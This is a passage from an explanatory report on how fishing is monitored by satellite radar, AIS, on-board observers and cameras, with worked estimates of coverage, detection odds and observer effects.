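Next, the researchers compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions. A ship rarely broadcasts at the exact moment of an image, so they used past tracks to estimate where a vessel of its type and speed was likely to be some minutes before or after each message. They scored every possible pairing of a broadcast with a detection as

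**score = probability of being at that spot × chance that the radar would detect the vessel × agreement between the two lengths**

The researchers calculated that the radar should have detected AIS-equipped vessels 17 million times, so they set the minimum score for a match at the level that produced 17 million matches. This makes the total plausible, but individual errors are still possible, especially in crowded water.

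The last step separated fishing vessels from other ships. Radar images are too coarse to show nets or winches, so a second neural network predicted whether each vessel was likely to be a fishing vessel from its estimated length and 11 maps of the surrounding area, about 100 kilometres across. The maps included depth, distance from port, water temperature and the usual traffic. The network was right 90.5% of the time on vessels whose type the researchers knew from AIS.

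About 30,000 vessels at any moment had no AIS match. The network classed 63% of them as fishing vessels when the researchers assumed that one-third of the vessels in its calibration data were fishing, and 77% when they assumed two-thirds. From these results, they estimated that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21–30% of other ships. The 72–76% range accounts only for uncertainty about this assumption, not for other possible errors in the method.

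Other errors could make the figure too low or too high. Radar misses most small vessels, which are less likely to carry AIS, so the true untracked share may be higher. It may also be lower, because vessels that broadcast where reception is poor count as untracked. The figure mostly describes coastal waters. Farther out, 60–90% of fishing vessels use AIS, so the three-quarters figure does not apply to the high-seas fleet.

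The radar data substantially changed the map of world fishing. Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of fishing in AIS data, but Asia accounted for 70% of the fishing vessels that radar detected. In the Mediterranean, AIS shows more than ten times as many fishing hours in European waters as in African waters, while the radar data show fishing fairly balanced between the two.

A vessel that is not publicly tracked may be fishing legally. It may be exempt from AIS because of its size or flag, and it may send VMS reports to its government every hour while counting as untracked in this study. Paolo and colleagues measured how much fishing the public cannot follow. They could not estimate what share of the untracked vessels broke a rule, because they had no access to the world's confidential VMS records, licences and catch reports.

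### The fleet in North Korean waters

Satellite counts come closer to evidence of law-breaking where the law permits little fishing. United Nations sanctions, for example, bar North Korea from selling fishing rights. In 2020, Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that publishes vessel-tracking data, and outside co-authors published a study of foreign vessels in North Korean waters.

Researchers combined several kinds of satellite data from 2017 and 2018. Many of the foreign vessels were pair trawlers, which stand out in photographs because they work in twos, pulling one net between them. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise the pairs in daytime images, then ordered much sharper images, with a resolution of 0.72 metres, to check that the vessels were trawlers. Radar images from three satellites confirmed the fleet's location and size.

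According to Global Fishing Watch's *New Technology Unveils Massive Illegal Fishing by Dark Fleets in North Korea*, the study found hundreds of industrial vessels from China that had probably violated the sanctions and caught almost half a billion dollars' worth of Pacific flying squid. It also found about 3,000 small North Korean boats in Russian waters in 2018, almost all of them fishing illegally.

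No satellite measured the squid. To get from a count of vessels to a catch, an analyst has to calculate something like

**catch = number of vessels × days fished per vessel × catch per vessel per day**

Repeated images can show how many vessels are fishing and roughly for how many days, but the daily catch per vessel has to be estimated from other sources, such as records of similar boats in neighbouring waters. If 800 vessels fished for 100 days each, they would take 80,000 t at 1 t a day and 120,000 t at 1.5 t a day, and the images would be identical in both cases. The vessel count can be good evidence of unauthorised fishing even if the catch estimate is rough.

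Global Fishing Watch repeated the work for the 2020 season with optical and radar images from 40 days, plus nightly images of lights (Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis*). The later global radar map by Paolo and colleagues showed that most of the undisclosed fishing around North Korea took place west of the peninsula, an area the earlier study had not concentrated on. The density there reached about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres, the highest in the world in 2017–2019. Activity peaked every May, during China's closed season in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea shut its borders in the pandemic.

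### Fishing in marine protected areas

Two papers in the same July 2025 issue of *Science* used satellite radar and AIS to look for industrial fishing in marine protected areas, and their main findings seem to conflict. In *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) reported that these areas averaged one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres when the satellite passed, one-ninth of the density in unprotected waters within EEZs. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025) detected industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024.

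Part of the difference comes from the choice of areas. Raynor and colleagues included only areas where the law explicitly bans industrial fishing, nearly 1,400 of them. Seguin and colleagues studied more than 3,000 coastal areas, many of which allow industrial fishing. A vessel detected in one of those may be harming fish populations without breaking the law.

The papers also use different measures. One reports the average density of vessels, and the other reports the share of areas with any detection in three years. In a protected area of 1,000 square kilometres with the low average density that Raynor and colleagues found, each satellite image would have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing a fishing vessel. A satellite passing every 12 days would take about 91 images in three years, and four or five of them would probably show a vessel. The same area could therefore count as having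 little fishing by the first measure and as fished by the second.

Seguin and colleagues also found that 67% of vessel detections in protected areas had no AIS match, rising to 80% in the category with the strictest management aims. Because these figures are shares of the vessels detected, a high share of untracked vessels is compatible with very little fishing overall. Eight untracked vessels out of ten give the same percentage as 800 out of 1,000.

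Some of the detected vessels may have been passing through rather than fishing. Seguin and Mouillot say the researchers checked this by comparing the number of radar detections in each area with the fishing hours estimated from AIS, and found a strong correlation. The correlation supports using detections to estimate fishing across many areas, but it cannot establish what any one vessel was doing. Including the untracked vessels raised the estimated fishing effort in protected areas by 28%, to an average of four hours per square kilometre a year.

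The two teams largely agree on the harder question of whether the bans work. Seguin and colleagues found that the size and remoteness of an area predicted fishing better than its management category did. Raynor acknowledges in *We tracked illegal fishing in marine protected areas* that her team cannot tell whether enforcement keeps vessels out or whether governments put the bans where few vessels fished anyway. Separating these explanations would require comparing fishing before and after a ban with fishing in similar waters that stayed open.

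### False AIS positions

Crews can also leave AIS on and broadcast the wrong position. The transmitter sends whatever coordinates it receives, usually from a satellite navigation receiver on board, and other ships have no automatic way to confirm them. A crew that feeds the transmitter false coordinates can appear to be far from a closed area while fishing inside it. The rule that Welch and colleagues used to find switch-offs would not flag this track because it has no gap.

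A vessel with an honest crew can still report a false position if someone outside the ship jams or imitates satellite navigation signals. Frontex (2026), the European Union's border agency, describes such interference as persistent in the Black Sea. In August and September 2025, it used two Romanian patrol vessels to test equipment that checks whether navigation signals from Europe's Galileo satellites are authentic. The equipment protects a ship from imitation signals, but it would not stop a crew from changing the coordinates before broadcasting them.

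Radar can expose a false position if a satellite passes at the right time. The image will show no ship at the position given in the AIS message, and may show a ship elsewhere that matches no message. An empty spot is strong evidence of a false position for a 60-metre trawler, which the radar almost always detects, but weak evidence for a 15-metre boat.

Radio detection locates the source of a signal without relying on the coordinates in the message. The European Fisheries Control Agency, which coordinates fisheries inspections among EU members, is testing the method with Unseenlabs and the European Space Agency in 2026. Garnelo reports in *La Agencia Europea de Control de la Pesca se apoya en satélites* that the pilot is meant to find vessels that send no AIS signal as well as those that send false positions. The pilot will support the fisheries agency's work with governments in West Africa,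 Central Africa and the south-west Indian Ocean. The two agencies had earlier worked with the Irish company Ubotica on using satellites and artificial intelligence to watch fishing in near real time.

The pilot can help with enforcement only if a detection reaches a patrol before the vessel leaves. The agency will also need to know how often the system misses vessels or puts them in the wrong place, which it could test by comparing detections with known vessel positions from VMS or patrols.

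### The missing name and catch

A radar detection that matches an AIS broadcast can be tied to a named vessel, provided the vessel is broadcasting its true identity. An unmatched detection is a bright spot with an estimated length. The typical error in that length was about 22 metres in the work by Paolo and colleagues, which is too large to pick a 30-metre trawler out of a fleet. Sharp photographs can narrow down the type of vessel, and Unseenlabs advertises that it can monitor dark ships over weeks and months, but an official still has to connect the detection to a registered vessel. Until then, a foreign government doesn't know which flag state to ask for an investigation.

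None of these sensors can measure the catch, even when the vessel's name is known. A trawler looks the same in a radar image whether its hold is empty or contains 200 t of fish.

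## Observers on board

An observer is a trained person, independent of the crew, who sails on a fishing vessel to record its catch. Unlike a satellite, an observer can identify and measure the fish as they come aboard and see what the crew throws back.

### Measuring a catch at sea

Once a purse seiner's crew has closed the net around a school of tuna, they scoop the fish into the hold with a brailer, a smaller net that holds several tonnes. The observer counts the scoops and judges how full each one is. If a 4 t brailer comes up 20 times and is three-quarters full on average, the catch is about

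**20 scoops × 4 t × 0.75 = 60 t**

To divide the 60 t among species, the observer takes a sample of fish from the scoops, then identifies and measures them. The sample has to be random, because an observer who reaches for the biggest fish will overstate the share of the larger species.

On a longliner, the fish arrive one at a time over many hours, as the crew hauls in a line with baited hooks. The observer records each fish's species and length, and whether the crew kept it or threw it back. Weight can then be estimated from length. The main difficulty is how long the haul takes. In the 2025 data, the western Pacific's observers recorded about 2,200 hooks per fishing day, and an observer who is eating, sleeping or measuring a fish cannot watch the next one. ICCAT warns in its manual for scientific observers that the catch is harder to monitor while the observer is taking biological samples.

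Observers matter most for fish that crews have little reason to record. Morrell, Dettloff and colleagues, in *Quantification of "observer effect" in the United States Atlantic pelagic longline fishery*, compared captains' logbooks with observers' records. The two generally agreed on the target species, but the logbooks may have under-reported less valuable species and bycatch (animals the crew did not mean to catch) by a factor of 1.4 to 5.4.

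Few fleets carry an observer on every trip, so scientists scale up from the trips that do. One common method, which Duarte and Cadrin (2024), in *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data*, describe, uses landings:

**fleet's discards = (observed discards ÷ observed landings) × fleet's landings**

If observers see 30 t of discards on trips that land 300 t, and the whole fleet lands 6,000 t, the fleet's estimated discards are 600 t. Observers saw only 30 t of that, and the other 570 t depends on the assumption that crews discard at the same rate when nobody is watching.

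### Scientific work, enforcement and pay

Some observers only collect data for scientists, while others also check whether the vessel obeys the rules, and their reports can lead to a legal case. FAO's *Monitoring Compliance* describes an older Canadian programme in which observers spent half their time at sea on enforcement and were trained to make 28 kinds of check, including checks on logbooks, gear and closed areas. Giving one person both jobs means the vessel needs one bunk instead of two, but it also gives the crew a stronger reason to hide things from the person who is supposed to collect representative data.

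WCPFC's convention has observers both collect scientific data and monitor compliance. They fill in a form with yes-or-no questions about the trip, such as whether the crew recorded their discards inaccurately. A "yes" to a question about a possible offence is an allegation, which the flag state then investigates. For 2025, observers reported inaccurate records of target-species discards 150 times on purse seiners and 41 times on longliners, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Regional Observer Programme* (2026).

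The web summary, WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Regional Observer Programme (ROP)* (2026), gives an illustrative estimate of 820 reports for the whole longline fleet by assuming 5% coverage and multiplying the 41 longline reports by 20. The data came from 518 purse-seine trips and 151 longline trips, so both gears had just under 0.3 reports per trip. The estimated longline total is larger only because far more longline trips had no observer.

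No new allegations of this kind have been added to the commission's case files since transfers stopped in 2025 while members decided how to handle them. The files therefore lack allegations from part of 2024 and from all the time since.

National and regional programmes supply the observers, and WCPFC's secretariat audits these programmes. Pacific Island programmes provide most of the observers on purse seiners. On longliners, Pacific Island programmes covered only about 2% of the catch in 2025, and much of the other data came from fishing nations such as Taiwan, Korea and the United States. A flag state that supplies observers for its own longliners has the same conflict of interest as one that keeps its own VMS records.

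The vessel's operator must give the observer the same standard of food, berth and medical care as its officers, at no cost to the observer or the observer's government. Wage arrangements vary. In the New England groundfish fishery, which catches cod, haddock and other fish that live near the seabed, the US fisheries service at first contracted with the companies that supplied monitors. *Costs of at-sea monitoring under government and private contracts*, by Ardini, Demarest and McArdle, compares that arrangement with private contracts. A private contract can make the fishing industry the monitoring company's customer, which gives the company a reason to avoid upsetting the vessels it monitors.

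### Coverage rules and the recovery after the pandemic

Observer coverage is the share of trips, sets or fishing days with an independent observer on board. Both Pacific tuna commissions require 100% coverage of large purse seiners in the tropical tuna fishery, but only 5% coverage of longliners. In the eastern Pacific, smaller purse seiners have almost no observers, according to FiskerForum's *Closing tuna blind spots* (2025).

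WCPFC suspended its observer requirements during the pandemic and began lifting the suspensions in January 2023. By then many trained observers had left for steadier work, so the island programmes had to rebuild. In *Status of Observer Data Management*, Panizza, Vidal and colleagues (2026) tracked the recovery for the Pacific Community, which manages the commission's scientific data. They counted purse-seine trips from VMS records and checked how many had a confirmed observer. The last column of the table comes from WCPFC's annual report.

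| Year | Purse-seine trips | Trips with a confirmed observer | Share | Longline trips with observer data entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,085 | 310 | 15% | 420 |
| 2022 | 2,173 | 377 | 17% | 471 |
| 2023 | 2,119 | 1,585 | 75% | 525 |
| 2024 | 2,461 | 2,189 | 89% | 456 |
| 2025 | 2,217 | 1,880 | 85% | 151 (incomplete) |

The 518 purse-seine trips in WCPFC's report are only those for which staff had entered 2025 data by 19 May 2026, so they greatly understate observer coverage. The true share of trips with an observer may be higher than 85%, because some observer programmes do not send lists of their placements, and some of the trips counted from VMS may not have been fishing trips. In 2025 the confirmed share was 100% for vessels flagged to Papua New Guinea, 65% for Japan's, 63% for Korea's and 22% for the European Union's.

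Longline coverage is harder to judge because each government chooses whether to measure it in trips, days at sea, days fished or hooks. A government that puts observers on 5% of trips, but picks trips half as long as average, covers only about 2.5% of the fishing days. The totals can also be disputed. For 2024, Vanuatu reported observers on 6 of 48 longline trips, or 12.5%, while Panizza and colleagues counted 5 of 118, or 4.2%, from the data submitted.

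China reported 10.3% coverage for 2025, but the data it had submitted by August 2026 covered 3.1%. The gap may narrow as more data arrive, and the lower figure excludes fishing outside the commission's area. Across all longline fleets, observer data covered 6.7% of hooks in 2024 and 4.1% so far for 2025.

### The chance of missing a practice altogether

Suppose crews illegally discard fish on *k* of a fleet's trips in a year, and a programme places observers on a share *f* of all trips at random. Each of the *k* trips has a chance of 1 − *f* of sailing without an observer. The programme misses the practice only if all *k* trips do so, and the chance of that is the product of the separate chances:

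**chance of missing the practice = (1 − f)^k**

With 5% observer coverage, a practice that occurs on 20 trips has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of going unobserved. It would have to occur on 59 trips for that chance to fall below 5%. FiskerForum reported that the Global Tuna Alliance, an industry group, wants at least 20% coverage in the eastern Pacific as a step towards 100%. At 20% coverage, a practice that occurs on 20 trips would have about a 1% chance of going unobserved.

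The formula also assumes that an observer always notices the practice. If observers notice it only half the time, perhaps because crews discard fish while the observer sleeps, 5% coverage is equivalent to 2.5%, and the chance of missing it rises to 60%.

This calculation is too optimistic if some vessels never carry an observer, or if crews stop the practice when one is aboard. If a practice occurs only on unobserved trips, observers will miss it at any level of coverage below 100%.

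### Vessels that observers do not reach

Fisheries scientists call the error from placing observers on vessels non-randomly a deployment effect. The smallest boats, for example, may be unable to take observers because they have nowhere for an observer to sleep. A workshop held by the US National Observer Program concluded that increasing coverage of the vessels that can take observers does not remove this error, although the error is likely to be small if the other vessels fish in much the same way.

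Observers' own preferences can have the same effect. In the western Pacific, they were at first reluctant to work on large freezer longliners, which stay at sea longer than other longliners. The average observed longline trip lasted 35–40 days until about 2016, then rose to around 50 days once observers accepted these placements. The earlier data therefore probably contained too few trips by the largest vessels.

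Skippers may also influence which trips carry observers. *The frequency and quantity of Alaskan groundfish catcher-vessel landings* (Faunce and Barbeaux, 2011) examines a fishery whose rules let skippers decide, within limits, when and where to carry an observer. A skipper could take one on a trip where he expected little bycatch, and the authorities would then apply that trip's low bycatch rate to his other trips.

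Position data can help test whether unobserved vessels differ from observed ones. NMFS's *Observing Unobserved Fishing Characteristics in the Drift Gillnet Fishery for Swordfish* (2021) combined VMS tracks with logbooks, landings, permits and observer records, and compared vessels that sometimes carried observers with those that never did, which it called "unobservable". Such a comparison can show whether the two groups fish in different places or for different lengths of time, but not what the unobservable vessels throw overboard.

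### Crews that fish differently when watched

An observer effect is a change in the crew's behaviour because an observer is aboard. Curtis (2010), in *Probing past precision*, pointed out that this change costs the crew least when observers cover few trips. If careful fishing costs a vessel 10% of a trip's revenue, being careful only on the observed 5% of trips costs about 0.5% of its annual revenue.

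Landings can sometimes suggest that unobserved vessels are discarding fish. On Georges Bank, off New England and Nova Scotia, Canada banned the discarding of groundfish, and observers covered about 10% of the fishing. TRAC (2004), a joint Canadian and US assessment committee, compared the mix of species landed from observed and unobserved trips. Suppose observed vessels land 3 t of cod for every 10 t of haddock, while unobserved vessels land 200 t of cod with 1,000 t of haddock. At the observed ratio, the unobserved vessels would have landed 300 t of cod, so they may have discarded about 100 t. This inference holds only if both groups fished similar grounds in the same season with similar gear.

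Benoît and Allard published a more general test in 2009, which compares each vessel with itself. The test pairs an observed trip with an unobserved trip that the same vessel made just before or after it, and calculates

**difference = (observed landings − unobserved landings) ÷ the vessel's average unobserved landings**

If a vessel that averages 10 t per trip without an observer lands 7 t with one and 10 t on the next trip, the difference is −30%. One pair of trips is weak evidence because landings vary from trip to trip. The test therefore also compares pairs of consecutive unobserved trips. If pairs that include an observed trip differ more than pairs that don't, the crews have probably changed their behaviour.

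Duarte and Cadrin tried this test and several others on simulated fleets of 100 vessels, in which they set the true observer effect themselves. Simple comparisons of observed and unobserved averages gave a false alarm at least 75% of the time when observers went more often to vessels with large or small catches. The paired test still worked when placement was uneven and could reliably detect changes as small as 12%, but it failed at high coverage, when few unobserved trips remained for comparison. A statistical model that allowed for differences between vessels was the most consistent, but at the lowest coverage it could not reliably detect a change smaller than 45%. A programme with 5% coverage could therefore miss a substantial observer effect.

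The same tests gave conflicting results when applied to real landings by New England trawlers from 2018–2019, with 14.2% observer coverage. Four of the five tests found no significant effect, while the model estimated that groundfish landings were 38% lower on observed trips. The result of one version of the paired test depended on which neighbouring trip the computer happened to pick, and it found an effect in 42% of 500 runs.

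Other evidence from New England is stronger. Since 2010 the fishery has divided its quota among cooperatives, whose members can trade it. A skipper who catches cod without enough quota must lease some, and has a reason to discard the fish if

**price of leased quota > what the fish will sell for**

In *Peer Review Report for the Groundfish Plan Development Team Analyses*, Holland, Kerr and colleagues (2019) reviewed four studies of the problem. One found that discarding would have paid on some trips, notably for cod and yellowtail flounder in certain years. Another found that the same vessels fished differently with an observer aboard, although unobserved trips were shorter, which may explain part of the difference in catch. A third used catches on observed trips to predict cod catches on unobserved ones, and its predictions differed from the recorded catches. The reviewers judged that the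 studies together established an observer effect and that official figures probably underestimated discards on unobserved trips, but they could not say by how much.

Coverage in the fishery ranged from 14% to 32% between 2010 and 2019. In 2021 the regional council amended its plan to aim for 100%, using observers and cameras together. Full coverage leaves crews no unobserved trips to exploit, but they can still try to influence what the observer writes down.

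### Pressure on observers

Observers may spend weeks on a vessel with the people whose offences they are supposed to report. WCPFC's records for 2015–2025 contain 173 allegations that an operator or crew assaulted, obstructed, intimidated or otherwise interfered with an observer. A further 127 allegations concern requests not to report something. These requests could range from pleas to bribes, which the commission's totals do not separate.

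Few of the flag states' investigations have ended in punishment.

| Allegation, 2015–2025 | Cases | Not yet resolved | No infraction found | Warning | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault, obstruction or intimidation | 173 | 86 | 76 | 9 | 2 |
| Request not to report an event | 127 | 72 | 45 | 7 | 3 |
| Inadequate food, berth or medical care | 102 | 42 | 43 | 7 | 10 |

Eleven of the interference cases from 2015 are still open. Some of the allegations may be mistaken, and many would be hard to prove because the only independent witness is the person making the complaint. Operators received sanctions more often over food and accommodation than over interference, perhaps because a missing bunk is easier to prove than a threat. The figures exclude recent cases that have not reached the commission's files and cases that observers were too frightened to report.

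WCPFC's current safety measure, adopted in 2017, sets out what captains, flag states and observer programmes must do if an observer dies, goes missing, is presumed to have fallen overboard, suffers a serious illness or injury, or is assaulted or threatened. Members have reported seven incidents under the measure and its 2016 predecessor. Flag states closed six with a finding of no infraction, and one remains open. The commission publishes only the number of incidents and their outcomes, not how many observers died or how.

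Observers now also have two-way communication devices that work independently of the vessel's equipment, and the secretariat's audits found them in use across the regional programme. The devices let observers call for help without asking the captain's permission, though the nearest help may be days away. The commission was due to review the measure by 2019, but no member has yet proposed changing it.

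### Cost and space

An observer costs roughly the same per day on a small boat as on a large one. A hypothetical fee of $500 a day would be 25% of revenue for a boat that earns $2,000 a day, but just over 1% for one that earns $40,000. A small boat may also have to leave a crew member ashore to free a bunk. These are reasonable objections to putting an observer on every small vessel, but they apply much less to a large freezer longliner that stays at sea for months.

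Even for large vessels, the number of observers needed is a problem. In 2024, the western Pacific's regional programme recorded 27,508 observer days at sea on longliners. Observers recorded 34.6 million hooks during those days, while all longline fleets in the area set about 638 million hooks that year. At the same ratio, full coverage would take roughly 500,000 observer days a year, almost nine times the 57,726 that the programme recorded on purse seiners in 2019.

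Someone also has to enter the observers' data. By July 2026, the Pacific Community had received data from 1,809 purse-seine trips for 2025 but had entered the data from only 939. The commission's annual funding for this work, $923,904, has not risen since it began, and the Pacific Community can no longer supplement it from other sources. More observers would add to the backlog unless the commission also paid for more data entry. Fisheries authorities have turned to cameras partly because bunks and trained people are in short supply.

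## Cameras on board

In electronic monitoring (EM), cameras and sensors record the fishing, and a reviewer on land watches some or all of the video after the trip. The equipment can run on every trip, even on a boat too small to carry an observer. About 500 vessels in 12 fisheries were using EM by 2009, according to *Workshop on fully documented fishery* (2010), a report from the Danish research institute DTU Aqua.

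### From the deck to the reviewer

*The commercial groundfish integration program*, by Canada's fisheries department (DFO), describes a typical system, carried by boats that catch groundfish with hooks and lines off British Columbia. A satellite navigation receiver logs the vessel's position and speed. Sensors for hydraulic pressure and drum rotation together show when the crew was working the gear. Several cameras film the catch. Before releasing a fish, the crew must hold it in front of a measuring board, in clear view of a camera, so that a reviewer can identify it and check its size.

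The cameras record to a hard drive, which the contractor Archipelago Marine Research collects when the vessel unloads. Some suppliers are developing satellite links to replace the hard drives, according to FAO's *Electronic Monitoring Minimum Standards Harmonization* (2025), the report of a workshop on cameras in tuna fisheries.

Reviewers then have to count the fish of each species from hours of video. This is easiest on hook-and-line boats, where the fish come over the side one at a time. A 2002 trial on British Columbia's halibut boats used both cameras and observers on about 55% of 59 trips, and the two estimates of the total catch agreed within 2%. Totals can agree even when reviewers misidentify species, because mistaking one kind of rockfish for another does not change the total. Reviewers in British Columbia cannot reliably tell some rockfish apart, and in Japanese trials it was difficult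 to determine the weight and sex of fish from video.

### Full review and audit

A programme can pay reviewers to watch all the video and use their counts as the official catch record. Alternatively, it can keep the skipper's logbook as the official record and audit it against a sample of the video.

Auditing part of the video costs much less than watching all of it or using observers. Archipelago Marine Research (2011) put the cost of this approach for British Columbia's hook-and-line fleet at about C$200 per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the landed catch. Watching all the video would cost about C$500 a day, and using observers about C$800. Archipelago sells camera monitoring, so it has an interest in this comparison.

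The sampling makes "coverage" harder to define for cameras than for observers. The workshop that FAO reported on recommended that tuna commissions calculate it as

**EM coverage = share of fishing effort recorded × share of recordings reviewed**

A fleet that records all its fishing and reviews 10% of the video has the same 10% coverage as a fleet that records 10% of its fishing and reviews all of the video. Cheating is much riskier in the fleet that records everything, because no skipper knows which tenth of the video the reviewers will watch, while a skipper without a camera in the other fleet knows that nobody will check.

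### How British Columbia checks a logbook

Before 2006, British Columbia's hook-and-line and trap fleets worked under separate licences for halibut, rockfish and other groups of species. Each fleet threw back fish that another fleet was licensed to catch. The discarded fish were often dead, and nobody had a reliable estimate of how many were thrown back. Observers on every trip would have cost too much for boats with a crew of one or two. The government offered the industry tradable individual quotas, but warned that the industry could lose the fishery if it did not fix the monitoring. Fishers and officials then spent two years designing the system described in *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009).

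It works as follows:

1. For every fishing event (one setting and hauling of the gear), the skipper writes down how many fish of each species came up, including those thrown back or shaken off the hook at the surface.
2. Cameras record every event. A skipper may take an observer instead, but this happened on only 17 of 1,274 trips in the 2008–09 season.
3. At the dock, an independent validator weighs the whole catch. The validator also counts the fish of each quota species that the vessel was not targeting.
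4. Within two weeks of unloading, a reviewer counts the fish in about 10% of the trip's events, chosen at random. That means one event for a trip with up to 14, two for a trip with 15–24, and so on.
5. If the video and the logbook agree within a set tolerance for those events, the logbook becomes the official record of the number of fish caught on the whole trip.
6. If they do not agree, the vessel may have to pay for a review of all the video, and for an observer on its next trip.

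The dockside count is meant to catch a different kind of cheating, in which a skipper records fish at sea but doesn't land them legally. Suppose a halibut skipper hauls up yelloweye rockfish without enough quota to cover them. He could record them honestly in front of the camera, then dump them on the way home, use them as bait or land them illegally. The dockside count would expose him because it would be lower than the number in his logbook. Landed weight would not be enough to reveal the missing fish, since the average weight of a yelloweye varies widely between trips. The dockside counts also feed into a rating that determines how much of a skipper's video gets reviewed, according to *Catch Shares & Monitoring Systems* (2011), by the American environmental group Environmental Defense Fund.

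The rule is stricter for rockfish, and crews must keep every one for the validator to sort, because most die after capture and some species look alike on video.

### Why most of the video can go unwatched

The skipper has to fill in the logbook without knowing which events a reviewer will choose. If he falsifies *k* of a trip's *n* events badly enough to exceed the tolerance, and the reviewer picks one event, then

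**chance of detection = k ÷ n**

A skipper who falsifies five events out of ten has a 50% chance of being caught on that trip, and about a 97% chance over five such trips. If he falsifies one out of ten, the chance is 10% for the trip. The audit is therefore better at stopping habitual cheating than a single lie. Stanley and colleagues compare it to the radar traps police use to discourage speeding.

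The penalty also does not require a court. A full review costs the owner money even if the discrepancy was an honest mistake, so skippers have a reason to count carefully on every trip.

A careful skipper could still cheat within the tolerances by leaving 5% of his yelloweye out of the logbook, then dumping another 5% before reaching the dock. If every skipper did this, the true catch would exceed the official one by 10% or more. Fishers who helped design the system thought this unlikely because they found it hard enough to pass the audit with an honest count.

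Stanley and colleagues could test this because the reviewed events are a random sample. They multiplied the average catch per reviewed event by the number of events in each part of the fleet to estimate the total catch independently of the logbooks. The table shows their results for yelloweye rockfish in 2008–09.

| What they compared | Fish in the logbooks | Fish in the other count |
|---|---|---|
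| The 2,968 reviewed events | 8,099 | 8,101 on video |
| The whole fleet's catch, against the dock | 72,384 | 72,152 at the dock |
| The whole fleet's catch, against an estimate scaled up from video | 72,384 | 71,666 (95% range: 52,440–94,398) |

The scaled-up estimate is close to the logbook total, but its range is too wide to rule out a 10% bias. The other two comparisons are more convincing. If all skippers had left out 5% of their fish, the logbooks would have shown about 7,700 for the reviewed events instead of 8,099. The dockside count was only 0.3% below the logbook total, which suggests little dumping.

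The match was looser in parts of the fleet. For vessels targeting rockfish in the outer coastal waters, the video estimate was 20% above the logbook total, though the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers were also insiders, as Stanley worked for the fisheries department and McElderry for Archipelago. In *Validation of Catch Estimates for Select Species*, a master's thesis that Stanley supervised, Gravelle (2015) tested four more species and found that the system gave good catch information in most cases.

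The more serious weakness is video that nobody can review. On 9% of trips in 2008–09, reviewers could not check the required 10% of events, and on most of those trips they could not check any. Equipment failed, water or slime covered the lens, the light was poor, or the skipper had not turned the system on. A skipper who could spoil the video whenever he liked would escape the audit. Reviewers noticed no suspicious pattern, but at first they did not record why they had rejected an event, so nobody could check for one systematically. Gravelle later examined the rejected events from 2011–12 and concluded that the reviewed ones were still representative.

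The fishery still works in much the same way. DFO's *Integrated fisheries management plan summary* (2024) reports about 250 active groundfish vessels, including trawlers, all of which are monitored at sea and at the dock.

### What Australian skippers reported after cameras arrived

British Columbia introduced cameras and new quotas together, so their effects are hard to separate. The effect of cameras is easier to isolate in Australia's eastern tuna longline fishery. From July 2015, its regular vessels had to carry cameras, and reviewers aimed to audit 10% of each vessel's hauls and send the results to the skipper. The rules on what skippers had to record did not change.

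Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, compared logbooks from the first two years of camera monitoring with those from the six years before. They used only the 28 vessels that fished in every year, so that boats joining or leaving the fleet would not distort the result.

| Logbook entries per 1,000 hooks | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
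| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish discarded | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| By-product (other species that crews usually keep) discarded | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Bycatch discarded | 3.11 | 6.88 |
| Contacts with turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Contacts with seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |

Reported discards roughly doubled, and reported contacts with turtles rose from one per 500,000 hooks to one per 83,000. The small change in target fish kept was not statistically significant. This pattern fits a change in reporting, because officials already checked the kept fish at landing and skippers had little to gain from misreporting them.

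The animals might also have become more common, or the crews might have fished differently. Emery and colleagues had no comparison fleet without cameras, so they could not rule out either. They thought it unlikely that so many species became easier to catch at once while landings stayed steady and the fleet fished much the same waters. Turtles and seabirds also breed too slowly to multiply several times in two years.

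Some of the extra discards were probably real, because crews were keeping fewer sharks and escolar, an oily deep-water fish. But this can explain very little of the rise. The bycatch that crews kept fell by 0.31 fish per 1,000 hooks, while reported discards of bycatch rose by 3.77, about 12 times as much.

A second Australian fishery, which catches gummy shark in gillnets, got cameras at the same time. Officials made clear that they mainly wanted better reports on dolphins and sea lions, and after six months they told skippers that they would tolerate incomplete records of discards. Reported contacts with dolphins rose from 0.0002 to 0.0022 per 1,000 metres of net, but reported discards of bycatch did not change significantly. Skippers probably improved the entries they expected somebody to check, since a change in conditions at sea would not have matched the officials' priorities so closely.

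A pilot in Palau supports the same conclusion. Longliners with cameras reported about the same catches and discards as those without, and the pilot included no random audits or feedback to skippers. This is weaker evidence than the Australian comparison because the Palau study compared different vessels rather than the same vessels over time.

More complete logbooks are not necessarily accurate. *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data* (Emery, Noriega and Parsa, 2023) found that, in the fishery that includes the gillnet boats, camera and logbook records matched well for most of the fish that crews kept but less well for discards, with large differences between boats. Even so, the Australian authority used the new reports to review and amend its rules for protecting wildlife, according to EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic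 Monitoring*.

### Software that counts the fish

Reviewers' time is a large part of the cost of cameras, so several programmes are trying to automate the review of footage. *AI Monitoring of Fishing on the Edge*, from the American conservation group The Nature Conservancy, describes a system that analyses video aboard a longliner and delivers catch counts by species within hours. The group claims that the counts rival those of expert reviewers, but the page gives no error rate. Human reviewers still validate the results.

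A single accuracy figure would not show whether the software identifies the catch reliably, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a longliner catches 100 albacore and 10 sharks. If the software misses 10 albacore and mistakes all the sharks for albacore, it will report the correct number of albacore but no sharks. A useful test would therefore measure, for each species, how many fish the software missed and how many it misidentified, on vessels and in weather not included in its training data.

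Software could also pick out suspicious events for people to watch. That would save time, but reviewers would never see the events it missed. Programmes that use software this way would still need people to watch a random sample of the footage, both to catch missed events and to measure how often the software was wrong.

### Rules without a requirement

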